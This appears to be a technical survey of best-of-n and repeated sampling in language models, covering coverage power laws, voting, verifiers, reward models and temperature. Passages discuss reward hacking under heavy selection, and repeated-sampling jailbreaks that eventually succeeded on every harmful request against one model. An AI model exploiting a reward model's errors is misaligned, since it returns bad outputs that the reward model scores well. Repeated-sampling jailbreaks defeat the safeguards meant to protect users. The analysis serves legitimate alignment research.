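In ordinary best-of-n, the number of draws controls both how thoroughly the method searches and how far the distribution can move from the original. Soft best-of-n adds a parameter, λ, so that the two can be controlled separately. It draws n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(score/λ). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), a λ close to zero gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large λ gives back the original distribution. As n grows with λ fixed, the result approaches a tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's original probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the total to one.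 This tilted distribution has the highest average score of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the original.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for scores between 0 and R, the divergence of soft best-of-n is at most log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/λ))), which approaches R/λ as n grows. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) shows that soft best-of-n never diverges further than the tilted distribution it approaches. This second limit is often much lower. If half of all outputs score 1, the other half score 0 and λ is one third, it is 0.50 nats, while the first bound approaches 3.

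Phan and colleagues also estimate the divergence from the selection weights alone. For n drafts, the estimate is log n minus the entropy of the weights, which measures how evenly they are spread. Four drafts with weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.39 − 0.94, or 0.45 nats. The average of this estimate over many batches is an upper bound on the true divergence, and it exceeds the tilted distribution's divergence by less than log 2. In a test with eight possible outputs, the shift was fairly small when the scorer favored common outputs and substantially larger when it favored rare ones.

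### What the model's own probabilities show

Good answers from search are often more probable than the model's ordinary ones, like the coin run with extra heads. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) uses power sampling, which works without a verifier. The method aims to sample from a distribution formed by raising each whole text's probability to a power such as 4 and then rescaling, so texts that were already likely gain the most. On the MATH500 mathematics problems, it nearly matched reinforcement learning. The texts produced after reinforcement learning were also concentrated at high probabilities under the model before that training.

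Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, found that power samplers do not reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computing. They also found that best-of-n with appropriate grading reproduced most of the samplers' gains, and they conclude that the benefit comes from selecting texts to which the model already assigns high probability.

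*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a similar movement during training. Across 16 reasoning traces sampled per problem, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards increasingly produced answers with low perplexity under the original model.

High probability does not explain all of the improvement, though. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), power sampling raised single-answer accuracy on MATH500 but scored about 5 to 14 points below reinforcement learning on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. On the 2025 AIME problems, a 4-billion-parameter base model got 13.75% right with power sampling and 13.33% when it took the most probable token each time.

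Step-by-step measurements can also miss a large shift in the whole output. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied agents that perform long tasks over many turns. On the Terminal-Bench tasks, the trained agents' actions had an average surprisal of 12.2 nats under the starting model, close to the 10.25 nats for that model's own actions. But the log ratio of the two models' probabilities reached about 228 nats for the trained agents' complete successful attempts, compared with about 26 for the starting model's successful attempts.

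Best-of-n can make any text at most n times as likely, so it would need at least 10⁹⁹ draws to produce a ratio that large. But the two measurements cover different text, since only the figure for complete attempts includes the model's written reasoning. The ratio also includes changes in wording that don't affect the result, so it doesn't show that the starting model needed anywhere near 10⁹⁹ attempts to succeed at the task.

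### What the measures miss

Length distorts all of these comparisons. Total surprisal mostly ranks long texts above short ones. Average surprisal per token corrects for this but can hide a single rare choice. A token with a probability of one in a million adds about 20 bits to the total for a text of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.02 bits to its average. *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2024) notes that perplexity still depends on text length and punctuation, and uses phrases of a fixed length.

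Selection also shifts long texts less per token. With a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best of 1,000 runs of 100 tosses has about 98% heads, but the best of 1,000 runs of 10,000 tosses has only about 91%, because lucky and unlucky stretches mostly cancel out in a long run. The number of samples, n, has to grow exponentially with the length of the output to allow the same drift per token. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) analyzes best-of-n when n grows this way.

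The model's own probabilities are the right ones for measuring how far a search has moved from that model, but they may be poor estimates of how often people would write such a text, or of whether it is true. *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* uses a test that compares a model's perplexity on an original scientific abstract and an altered version, and counts the one with lower perplexity as the model's choice. The test scores these choices for accuracy because the altered abstract can have the lower perplexity.

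Unusual text is not necessarily harmful, or vice versa. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compares how Google's Gemma models and several reward models rank possible one-token answers. The reward models ranked taboo and toxic answers lowest. The Gemma models did not rank them lowest when each answer was scored by the sum of its log-probabilities under a "best" and a "worst" version of the prompt.

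KL divergence can be small even when a rare harm becomes much more likely. If selection raises the probability of one harmful output from one in a million to one in a thousand and leaves the relative probabilities of all other outputs unchanged, the divergence is only about 0.006 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* suggests that bounds on the divergence could help risk managers keep a system close to a safe reference model. The probability of any kind of output can rise by at most the square root of half the divergence, but in this example that limit is 5.4 percentage points, more than 50 times the actual rise.

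Quality can also fall while the divergence stays within its bound of log n, where n is the number of draws. Aminian and colleagues used a reward model to choose among a one-billion-parameter language model's answers to prompts from a safety test set, and had another language model judge the chosen answers. With a weak reward model, the chosen answers got worse when n was large. Soft selection reduced this decline.

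## Why coverage keeps rising with more samples

Drawing 10,000 samples provides about 13 bits of selection, enough to find the kinds of output that a model produces about once in 10,000 tries. How much this helps depends on how many problems have correct answers that rare. Brown and colleagues measured the effect by sampling models up to 10,000 times per problem and recording coverage, the fraction of problems with at least one correct sample.

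### Up to 10,000 attempts per problem

The study used five sets of problems. GSM8K and MATH contain math questions, and a sample counts as correct if its final answer matches the answer key. MiniF2F requires proofs in Lean, a formal language with an automatic proof checker. CodeContests requires programs that pass hidden tests. SWE-bench Lite requires repairs to real software that pass the project's own tests. Each repair attempt involves a long exchange between the model and a set of tools, so the researchers stopped at 250 attempts there.

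| Model | Problems | Solved with one sample | Solved with many samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B (base model) | CodeContests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000 samples) |
| Pythia-160M (base model) | MATH | 0.27% | 57% (10,000 samples) |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct (post-trained) | MATH | 27% | 98.4% (10,000 samples) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct (post-trained) | SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 samples) |

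Gemma-2B's coverage rose more than 300-fold, but all of its correct programs came from ten of the study's 140 CodeContests problems. Its 0.02% success rate per sample corresponds to roughly 280 correct programs among 1.4 million samples. If every problem had had the same 0.02% chance per sample, 10,000 samples per problem would have solved about 86% of them.

Most of the coverage curves roughly follow the formula

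coverage ≈ exp(a × nᵇ)

where a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. At n = 1 the formula gives eᵃ. As n grows, nᵇ shrinks toward zero and coverage approaches 100%. A curve through Gemma-2B's two results has a ≈ −8.5 and b ≈ −0.127, and gives about 0.9% at 100 samples. The formula fits some cases poorly, most strikingly the Lean proofs. It also has full coverage built in, because every curve of this shape reaches 100% eventually, whether or not the model could ever solve every problem.

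### One problem and many problems

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this shape puzzling. If a model solves a given problem with probability p per attempt, its miss rate after n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls exponentially. For p = 0.01, the miss rate halves every 69 attempts. But a benchmark's average miss rate falls much more slowly, as a power law, so each halving requires multiplying the number of samples by a fixed factor.

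The explanation is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. Take a benchmark of three problems, which a model solves with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01 and 0.0001 per attempt:

| Samples per problem | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0001 | Expected coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.01% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 10% | 0.1% | 37% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 1% | 55% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% |
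| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 88% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each problem goes from hard to nearly certain to be solved over about a hundredfold increase in samples. Because the three problems do this at different sample counts, coverage climbs steadily, by 12 to 20 points for every tenfold increase in samples. If all three had the average success probability of 0.17, ten samples would give 84% coverage and 100 would give nearly 100%. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that a spread in difficulty always lowers coverage below that of equally hard problems with the same average probability.

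After n samples, a search has usually solved the problems whose chance p of being solved by a single sample is well above 1/n, and missed those with p well below it. The share of problems still unsolved is therefore roughly the share with p below 1/n. Taking ten times as many samples reaches correct answers that are ten times rarer, and the coverage curve shows how many problems have answers at each level of rarity. The model's distribution stays the same throughout, so a rising curve shows that the distribution contains many correct answers that a single sample almost never produces, not that the search has moved outside it.

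### How the power law arises

Three problems are too few for a true power law. Once n is far above 1/p for the hardest one, the misses vanish exponentially. A power law needs a supply of ever harder problems, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives it for any benchmark that has one:

1. Let f(p) be the density of problems at each success probability p. The average miss rate after n samples is the integral of (1 − p)ⁿ f(p) over all p.
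2. Suppose that f(p) is close to c × p^(α−1) when p is small. The share of problems with a success probability below some small x is then proportional to x^α, so a small α means many very hard problems.
3. Substitute z = np. For large n, (1 − z/n)ⁿ is close to e^(−z), which is tiny unless p is around 1/n or smaller.
4. The integral then comes to about c × Γ(α) × n^(−α), where the gamma function Γ(α) is a constant for a given α.

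Schaeffer and colleagues prove the same result and its converse. Under mild conditions, a benchmark's coverage can follow a power law with exponent α only if the density of hard problems has the form in step 2.

The standard example is the Beta distribution, a family of distributions between 0 and 1 with parameters α and β. Bay and Yearick show that if the problems' success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the miss rate after n samples shrinks as n^(−α). When α = β = 1, every success probability is equally common and the miss rate is exactly 1/(n + 1), which is 1 in 11 after ten samples and 1 in 101 after a hundred.

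Each halving of the misses multiplies the number of samples by 2^(1/α). The cost depends heavily on α:

| α | Each halving multiplies samples by | Samples needed to cut the misses left at 100 samples to one eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 800 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 6,400 |
| 0.25 | 16 | about 410,000 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | about 107 billion |

Coverage can therefore keep rising indefinitely but too slowly to reach high levels in practice. With α = 0.1, a search that leaves 40% of problems unsolved after 100 samples would need about 100,000 samples to cut that to 20%.

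These results describe large n, where coverage is already close to its limit. In that range, the negative logarithm of coverage, which Brown and colleagues' formula models, nearly equals the miss rate. At Gemma-2B's 7.1% coverage the two are far apart (2.6 and 0.93), so a good fit there is weaker evidence about how rare the hardest answers are.

### Checks on the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their account on Brown and colleagues' samples from Pythia models for 128 MATH problems. The failure rate on each problem fell exponentially with more samples, as the formula for a single p predicts, while the average followed a power law. They found the same pattern in data on jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to comply with a harmful request. The one exception was Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose average failure rate fell faster than any power law. Each of the 159 harmful requests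 succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so no group of nearly impossible requests slowed the average decline. Similar mathematics underlies some forecasts of rare harmful outputs in deployment.

The account also assumes that p stays fixed for a given model, prompt and setting. Bay and Yearick checked this with five runs of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, each with 256 attempts at each of 500 MATH problems. The success rate on a given problem varied between runs by little more than chance would produce. They attribute a correlation of about 0.0007, on a scale from 0 to 1, to differences between runs.

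Brown and colleagues noticed that when coverage is plotted against the logarithm of n, the curves of models in the same family have similar shapes but start at different points. Variation in problem difficulty could explain this. If a weaker model's success probability is a tenth of a stronger model's on every hard problem, the weaker model needs ten times as many samples for the same coverage, so its curve has the same shape but is shifted to the right.

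Damaging a model can have roughly this effect. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed some of the subnetworks, called experts, from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a post-trained model that uses only a few of its many experts for each token. They drew 2,048 answers to each of the 30 problems in the 2026 AIME. The intact model solved 29 problems. With half its experts removed, it solved the same 29 and needed 22 samples per problem instead of 20 to reach 90% of the original coverage. With 80% removed, it solved 27, including one that the intact model had missed, but reaching the same target took 1,319 samples per problem and about 60 times as many tokens.

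Other kinds of damage changed the shape of the curve. When Song and Zheng cut the width of the model's feed-forward layers by 40%, its AIME coverage fell to 63%. They estimated that the same loss of average accuracy, spread evenly over all problems, would have left coverage at 92%. Average accuracy therefore doesn't determine coverage at large n, because coverage depends on how many problems have become extremely hard, while accuracy mostly reflects the easier ones.

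### What zero successes prove

Coverage stayed at zero on CodeContests for all eight Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, even with 10,000 samples per problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained less code than that of the Llama and Gemma models.

A run of failures can show that p, the chance that one sample succeeds, is small, but not that it is zero. Setting the chance of n straight failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If p were higher than that, n straight failures would happen less than 5% of the time. After 10,000 failures, p is therefore probably below 0.03%. After the 128 failures per problem in *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, the limit is 2.3%, and a p below that could still be high enough to produce the successes that its later samples found.

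The Pythia result is stronger, because each model failed on every problem. The chance that all 1.4 million samples fail is at most e^(−10,000 × S), where S is the sum of the 140 success probabilities. By the same 5% standard, S is probably below 0.0003, so the average probability is at most about two in a million. Pythia-160M's average on MATH was 0.27%, more than a thousand times higher.

Some of these probabilities may be exactly zero. For CodeContests, Brown and colleagues used a decoding rule that excludes the least likely tokens, and they limited each program to 1,024 tokens. Either setting can make some correct programs impossible to sample.

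Problems with p = 0 limit how high coverage can rise. If the three-problem benchmark above had a fourth problem with p = 0, coverage could never exceed 75%. More generally, Bay and Yearick show that coverage approaches one minus the share of problems with p = 0, and they regard these problems as beyond the model's capability.

It is hard to predict how far coverage will rise, because no experiment can tell a success probability of zero from a tiny one. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, reanalyzed Brown and colleagues' published records and found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems in 10,000 samples each. If the chance that a sample succeeds is exactly zero for all 87, coverage can never exceed 38%. A common statistical convention credits each problem with an extra half success, which sets that chance at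 about 1 in 20,000 for those 87. The two assumptions give similar coverage at 1,000 samples, about 29% and 32%, but at 100,000 samples they give 38% and more than 99%.

Singh and Singh prove more generally that results from n samples per problem determine coverage for any number of samples up to n, but usually not beyond, and that adding more problems doesn't help. For example, Llama-3-70B-Instruct's coverage on MATH was about 97% at 1,000 samples. With only 16 samples per problem, even the exact distribution of success counts would have been consistent with coverage at 1,000 samples anywhere from 92% to 99.997%. With 64 samples per problem, the range would have narrowed to about a tenth of a percentage point around the right value.

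Forecasts avoid this uncertainty by assuming a shape for the distribution of problem difficulty. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) aims to predict coverage from a fixed sampling budget, and cautions that success probabilities on hard problems can be extremely small, so it is important to control and report the uncertainty. Singh and Singh tried such a forecast, fitting a Beta distribution to the results of 64 samples per problem and extrapolating to 1,000.

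On MATH, the forecast miss rates were a third to two fifths too high. On GSM8K, Llama-3-70B-Instruct was forecast to miss about 0.001% of problems, but the real figure was about 0.2%. The error came from a single problem, which the model solved in 13 of 10,000 samples. It solved every other problem more than 20% of the time, and a smooth Beta curve can't fit one isolated hard problem.

### Lucky guesses

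On GSM8K, MATH and AIME, the grader only compares the final answer with a key, so a sample can count as correct even if its reasoning is nonsense. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that ignored the question and printed a random number in that range would be right about once in 1,000 tries, and with 2,048 tries per problem it would cover about 87% of the problems. Without the key, nobody could tell which guess was correct.

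Coverage at small n is much harder to explain by random guessing. Twenty random guesses would cover only 2% of AIME problems, but 20 samples from the intact Qwen model covered 87%. The version with 80% of its experts removed needed 1,319 samples to reach the same level. Random guessing would cover about 73% with that many samples, so luck may explain some of that version's rarest successes. But broken models don't guess evenly over the possible answers. With 60% of its layers removed, the Qwen model got no AIME answer right in 2,048 samples per problem, although it still got some right on Minerva, another set of short-answer questions.

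Drawing fewer samples can limit the problem. In *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report coverage only up to 32 samples, which they consider enough to show how well a model explores.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives a formula for the effect. If a fraction α of a model's samples are correct (this α is unrelated to the exponent above) and a wrong sample passes the check with probability ε, the observed pass rate is α + (1 − α)ε. If one wrong sample in 1,000 passes, then under 1% of passing samples are wrong when the overall pass rate is 10%, about 10% are wrong when it is 1%, and all are wrong when it is 0.1%. The paper also reports that when human experts rechecked answers that had passed, the share of false passes rose with the number of samples it had taken to get a pass, and that language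 models acting as judges underestimated the error.

Brown and colleagues made a similar check by hand. They read 105 correct solutions to GSM8K problems by Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found valid reasoning in 96. They read 15 solutions to problems that the model solved at most 10% of the time. Eleven were valid, one was not, and the other three were for a problem with a wrong answer key.

That problem is an example of luck raising coverage. It asks for a gambler's average loss over three horse races. The correct answer is $3.50, but the answer key lists $3. Llama-3-8B-Instruct received credit because it sometimes made a mistake that led to $3. The larger and more accurate Llama-3-70B-Instruct never answered $3 in 10,000 attempts, and this was the only GSM8K problem it failed to "solve".

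The hand check suggests that moderately rare successes on easy questions usually come from reasoning rather than guessing. But it covered only 12 solutions to rarely solved problems with a correct answer key, too few to tell us much about answers that appear once in 10,000 samples. Brown and colleagues report no such check for Pythia-160M, so we don't know how much of its 57% on MATH came from reasoning. Its zero on CodeContests is consistent with their explanation that it was trained on too little code. The contrast between the two scores is also consistent with guessing, which can produce a correct number but almost never a program that passes a set of tests.

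Coverage also rose on tasks that are hard to pass by luck, so guessing can't be the whole explanation. Lean's proof checker examines every step, and with enough samples Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved more MiniF2F problems than GPT-4o, a much stronger model, did in one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, Brown and colleagues found 34 issues (11%) whose tests gave inconsistent results on the same code. They ran those tests 11 times for each solution and took the majority result, and the trend was similar when they excluded those issues.

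Tests can also make coverage look too low. On 35 of the 122 CodeContests problems that came with Python solutions, the tests rejected at least one solution that the dataset lists as correct, often because they accepted only one output when the problem allowed several. A model that can already solve such a problem may still need many samples to produce a program that prints the output the tests accept.

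## Recognizing the right sample

A person who asks a question usually wants one answer, so high coverage helps only if the search also has a selector, a rule for choosing the sample to return. Common selectors are a verifier, a vote among the samples and a reward model.

The selector also determines how often a harmful output is chosen. If 0.1% of a model's answers to some request contain a hidden flaw, a random choice among 1,000 samples is still flawed only 0.1% of the time. A scorer that ranks flawed answers highest raises the chance of selecting one to 63%, and a scorer that ranks them lowest reduces it almost to zero. Discarded samples can also cause harm, because an AI agent that runs every attempt on a real computer can do damage with an attempt that is later discarded.

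Accuracy after selection can't exceed coverage, because no selector can find a correct answer in a batch that lacks one. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) points out that this ceiling holds even if the samples depend on one another. A better verifier brings accuracy closer to the ceiling, but only more or better candidates can raise the ceiling.

### The gap between producing and picking

When an automatic check takes little compute, as Lean's proof checker does, nearly every gain in coverage becomes a gain in problems solved. A search on GSM8K or MATH has no such check, because the answer key is only for grading. Brown and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing an answer: the most common final answer, the answer that a reward model scored highest, and a vote weighted by each sample's reward-model score.

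On MATH, increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raised the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 82.9% to 98.44%. The largest accuracy gain from any of the three methods was less than one point, from 40.50% to 41.41%.

Bay and Yearick found the same gap on other problems. They reanalyzed the 10,000 samples per problem that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had produced for GSM8K and found that coverage reached 100% while voting stopped at 87%. On MATH-500, with 256 samples per problem from the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, coverage reached 88% and voting 45%.

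### Why a vote settles on the most common answer

Suppose a model answers a question with 12 half the time and with 15, the correct answer, 30% of the time. The other 20% of its answers are scattered over many different numbers. The more samples it draws, the less likely a vote is to be right:

| Samples | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
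| 10 | 97% | about 24% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | about 1% |

As the number of samples grows, each answer's share of the samples approaches its probability under the model, so the probability that the model's single most common answer wins the vote approaches 1. Bay and Yearick prove that voting accuracy therefore approaches the fraction of problems on which that answer is correct, a limit they call the modal ceiling.

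The correct answer can win a vote without a majority. If the model in the example gave 15 with probability 30% but no wrong answer with probability above 5%, a vote among 100 samples would almost always be right. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting was right on 45%. On the other 25%, the correct answer had less than half the votes but still won because the errors were spread across different answers.

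Voting improved on a single sample, which was correct about 27% of the time, but nearly all of the gain came within the first 64 samples. The most common answer soon became clear because the model's answers to a typical problem were only as diverse as about 13 equally common answers. Bay and Yearick suggest that more varied sampling might raise the accuracy that voting can reach. They propose an experiment to test this but have not run it.

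As the number of samples grows, voting more reliably returns the model's most common answer. With one sample, an answer that the model gives 1% of the time has a 1% chance of being the result. With thousands, its chance is practically zero if any other answer is clearly more common. Best-of-n with a suitable scorer would instead make the rare answer more likely with every extra sample. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, so it works for numbers and multiple-choice letters but not directly for proofs or essays, where nearly every sample is different.

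### How much information a selector needs

Sunkaraneni and colleagues prove with a simple case that extra samples don't make a good output easier to recognize. A model picks uniformly from M actions, all but one of which are good. Almost every sample is good if M is large, but the samples have the same distribution whichever action is bad, so a selector with no other information cannot identify the action to avoid, however many samples it has.

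Other information, such as test results or a judge with some knowledge of the task, makes selection possible. The judge can be weak. If it picks the better of two candidates 59% of the time, a majority vote over about 80 independent judgments will be right 95% of the time. If it picks correctly 54% of the time, the same reliability takes about 420 judgments.

These are roughly the success rates that Sunkaraneni and colleagues measured for a judge choosing between software repairs by Qwen3.6-27B. Giving the judge information about the code repository raised its rate from about 54% to 59%. With the same candidate repairs, this increased the selector's share of the gain that a perfect selector would have made over a single attempt from 24% to 40%. On difficult MATH problems and GSM-Plus, another set of math questions, the selector recovered 85% and 77% of the possible gain, far more than majority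 voting did. The near-flat curves in Brown and colleagues' experiment therefore reflect a limit of the selectors they tried, and a better selector can get much more from the same samples.

Repeating a judgment helps only if the judge is right more often than wrong on the pair being compared. If it picks the worse candidate 60% of the time, repeating the judgment makes the mistake nearly certain, just as voting does when the most common answer is wrong.

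A selector can also lower accuracy when few sets of samples contain a better answer than the first. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026) examines sets of five answers to the difficult multiple-choice science questions of GPQA-Diamond. In 520 of 594 sets, all five answers were the same. The first answer was right in 283 sets, and a later answer was right in only 18 of the others. A language model acting as selector chose a right answer in 5 of those 18 sets but replaced a right first answer with a wrong one in 15 other sets, so accuracy fell.

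### How reward models select odd outputs

A reward model can fail in the opposite way from a vote, by picking rare outputs that are bad. Suppose it scores outputs accurately from 0 to 1, except that it gives a perfect score to one worthless output in 10,000, and no good output scores that high. Its average error on ordinary samples is tiny, but best-of-100 returns a worthless output about 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 does so 63% of the time. Drawing more samples helps at first because better answers turn up, but eventually hurts because outputs that the reward model misjudges turn up too. Researchers call this later harm reward hacking or overoptimization.

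Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyzed this trade-off. They write ε² for the reward model's average squared error on samples from the language model. They then compare the search with a target, some better distribution over outputs that one would like to match, and measure how far the target is from the language model with a coverage coefficient:

C = the average, over outputs drawn from the target, of (probability under the target ÷ probability under the language model)

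C is a different measure from coverage of a set of problems, and a smaller C is better. If the language model is correct once in 100 tries and the target consists of its correct outputs in their original proportions, each correct output is 100 times as likely under the target as under the model, so C = 100.

Huang and colleagues prove that, for targets with C of 16 or more, every selection method has a worst case in which the average true score falls short of the target's by at least ¼√(Cε²). With C = 100 and a typical error ε of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the shortfall is at least 0.25. The reward model therefore has to be more accurate when good outputs are rarer.

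For best-of-n with scores from 0 to 1, their upper limit on the shortfall is, apart from a constant factor,

C × log(1/ε²) / n + √(nε²)

The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain something as good as the target. The second grows because best-of-n can raise the average squared error n-fold. With C = 10 and ε² of one in a million, the sum is about 0.17 for 1,000 samples, 0.11 for 10,000 and 0.32 for 100,000. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the shortfall grows like the second term. In practice, the number of samples at which the shortfall starts to grow may be unknown for a given prompt.

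Even with the best choice of n, the worst-case shortfall of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), so reducing the reward model's typical error by a factor of 1,000 reduces the shortfall by a factor of 100. Huang and colleagues propose a method, InferenceTimePessimism, whose shortfall shrinks in proportion to ε, which matches the theoretical minimum up to a constant.

The method draws n samples, sets a threshold score, discards outputs below it and accepts the others with a probability that increases linearly with the score. For scores from 0 to 1, a separate parameter, β, limits how much more likely any output can become to a factor of roughly 1/β. Once n is large enough, increasing it further doesn't raise this limit, so the performance guarantee doesn't get worse.

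InferenceTimePessimism was tested on post-trained models, including Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K with 8,192 samples per problem, ordinary best-of-n with a small reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single sample, while InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 0.9%. With a larger reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism by 12.4%. Many of the differences between the two methods were within the margin of error, and the figures for InferenceTimePessimism use the best value of β.

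Huang and colleagues suspect that the methods performed so similarly because each answer was either right or wrong. Their worst case for best-of-n requires a target that is fairly close to the language model on average but makes a few outputs far more likely. For example, if a target gives 1% of its probability to outputs that it makes 1,000 times as likely, and barely changes the rest, C is only about 11, although the largest ratio is 1,000. When the target consists of all the correct outputs in their original proportions, every correct output has the same ratio, and best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to optimal.

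### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) lower the scores of individual answers that look unfamiliar. They train a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers from the language model. It reproduces familiar answers well and unusual ones badly, so its squared error measures how unusual an answer is. The search subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and returns the answer with the highest adjusted score.

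They tested this penalty on answers from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, training the second network only on GSM8K questions. The table gives accuracy at the best number of samples and then at 512, the largest number they tried:

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
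| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

In one GSM8K problem, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the question is how much David's and Raymond's amounts differ. The reward model's top-ranked answer out of 1,000 was a long explanation in numbered steps that halved David's amount instead of Sarah's and got 50 pounds, when the correct difference is 100. It also was not in the requested format, and the penalty moved it from first place to 996th.

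On MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult tasks from outside mathematics, choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked better than any use of the reward model, whose scores had become misleading. The penalty measures unfamiliarity, not error, so it would presumably also count against a correct solution written in an unusual way. Yu and colleagues' proof that the penalty improves on best-of-n covers only a simplified setting, in which the true reward is linear and several strong conditions hold.

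### Best-of-n when only comparisons count

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, by Ved Sriraman and Adam Block, defends plain best-of-n. Block is an author of all three papers, which reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions. Sriraman and Block argue that for tasks such as conversation or creative writing, people can say which of two answers they prefer but cannot give an answer a true numerical score. They therefore measure success by win rate, and measure the reward model's error by how often it ranks two ordinary samples in the wrong order.

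Under these assumptions, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n achieves the highest possible win rate in the worst case, up to a logarithmic factor. Huang and colleagues' worst cases depend on a few rare outputs with very high true scores. Those outputs hardly affect a win rate, because a vastly better answer and a slightly better one each count as one win.

Drawing too many samples still does harm under this measure, since the reward model's error on the selected outputs can grow in proportion to n. Sriraman and Block's remedy is in effect a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which picks at random from the top 1/M of the samples. Because M is fixed in advance, drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee.

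A disastrous answer counts as only one loss in a win rate, so a win rate is a reasonable aim for a chatbot whose worst answer is merely unhelpful but a poor one when a single output could do great damage. In that case, the cap on how much more likely any output can become provides more protection than the result about win rates.

### Toward typical outputs or away from them

Voting favors the model's most common final answer, more strongly as n grows. Yu and colleagues' penalty also favors ordinary outputs, but it compares the whole answer with the kind of text the model usually writes.

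Selection with a reward model favors the outputs it scores highest. At small n, these are mostly good outputs that the language model produces fairly often. As n grows, they become rarer, and the reward model's training data usually contains few examples like them, so its scores are least reliable where selection depends on them most. A fixed cap, as in a quantilizer or InferenceTimePessimism, limits how far selection can move from the language model's typical behavior, but it also gives up any good output beyond that limit.

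A verifier can take the result much further from typical behavior, which is why searches that reach beyond human results depend so heavily on verifiers. If a search draws samples until one passes, it returns a random draw from the model's passing outputs, with their relative probabilities unchanged. The verifier therefore moves the distribution only as far as passing the check requires. For example, a proof that the model finds once in 10,000 tries is rare, but its style and method will be typical of the model's successful proofs.

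When correct answers are rarer than wrong answers that pass the tests, the search mostly returns those wrong answers, especially the kinds the model produces most often.

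## How temperature and truncation set access to the tail

A selector can only choose among the texts the sampler produces, and decoding settings strongly affect what those are. Raising the temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and lowering it makes them rarer. Truncation rules, such as top-k, top-p and min-p, remove them.

Any temperature above zero changes only how many samples a search needs to find a text. Truncation removes texts from the set of possible outputs (the support), so a search can't find them however many samples it draws. This difference matters for the claim that a model's distribution anchors a search.

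### Temperature

Dividing every token's score by a temperature T before softmax has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to one:

p_T(token) = p(token)^(1/T) ÷ (the sum of p^(1/T) over all tokens)

A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favor the likely tokens, and higher ones flatten the distribution. Suppose a model can continue a text with four tokens, A, B, C and D:

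| Token | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.993 | 0.90 | 0.670 |
| B | 0.0060 | 0.07 | 0.187 |
| C | 0.0010 | 0.029 | 0.120 |
| D | 0.0000012 | 0.001 | 0.022 |

An output that needs D at three positions, and whose other tokens are certain, has a probability of one in a billion at temperature 1. A search over 100,000 samples then has a 0.01% chance of finding it. At temperature 2 its probability is about 1 in 90,000, and the same search has a 67% chance of finding it. At temperature 0.5 its probability is about two in 10¹⁸.

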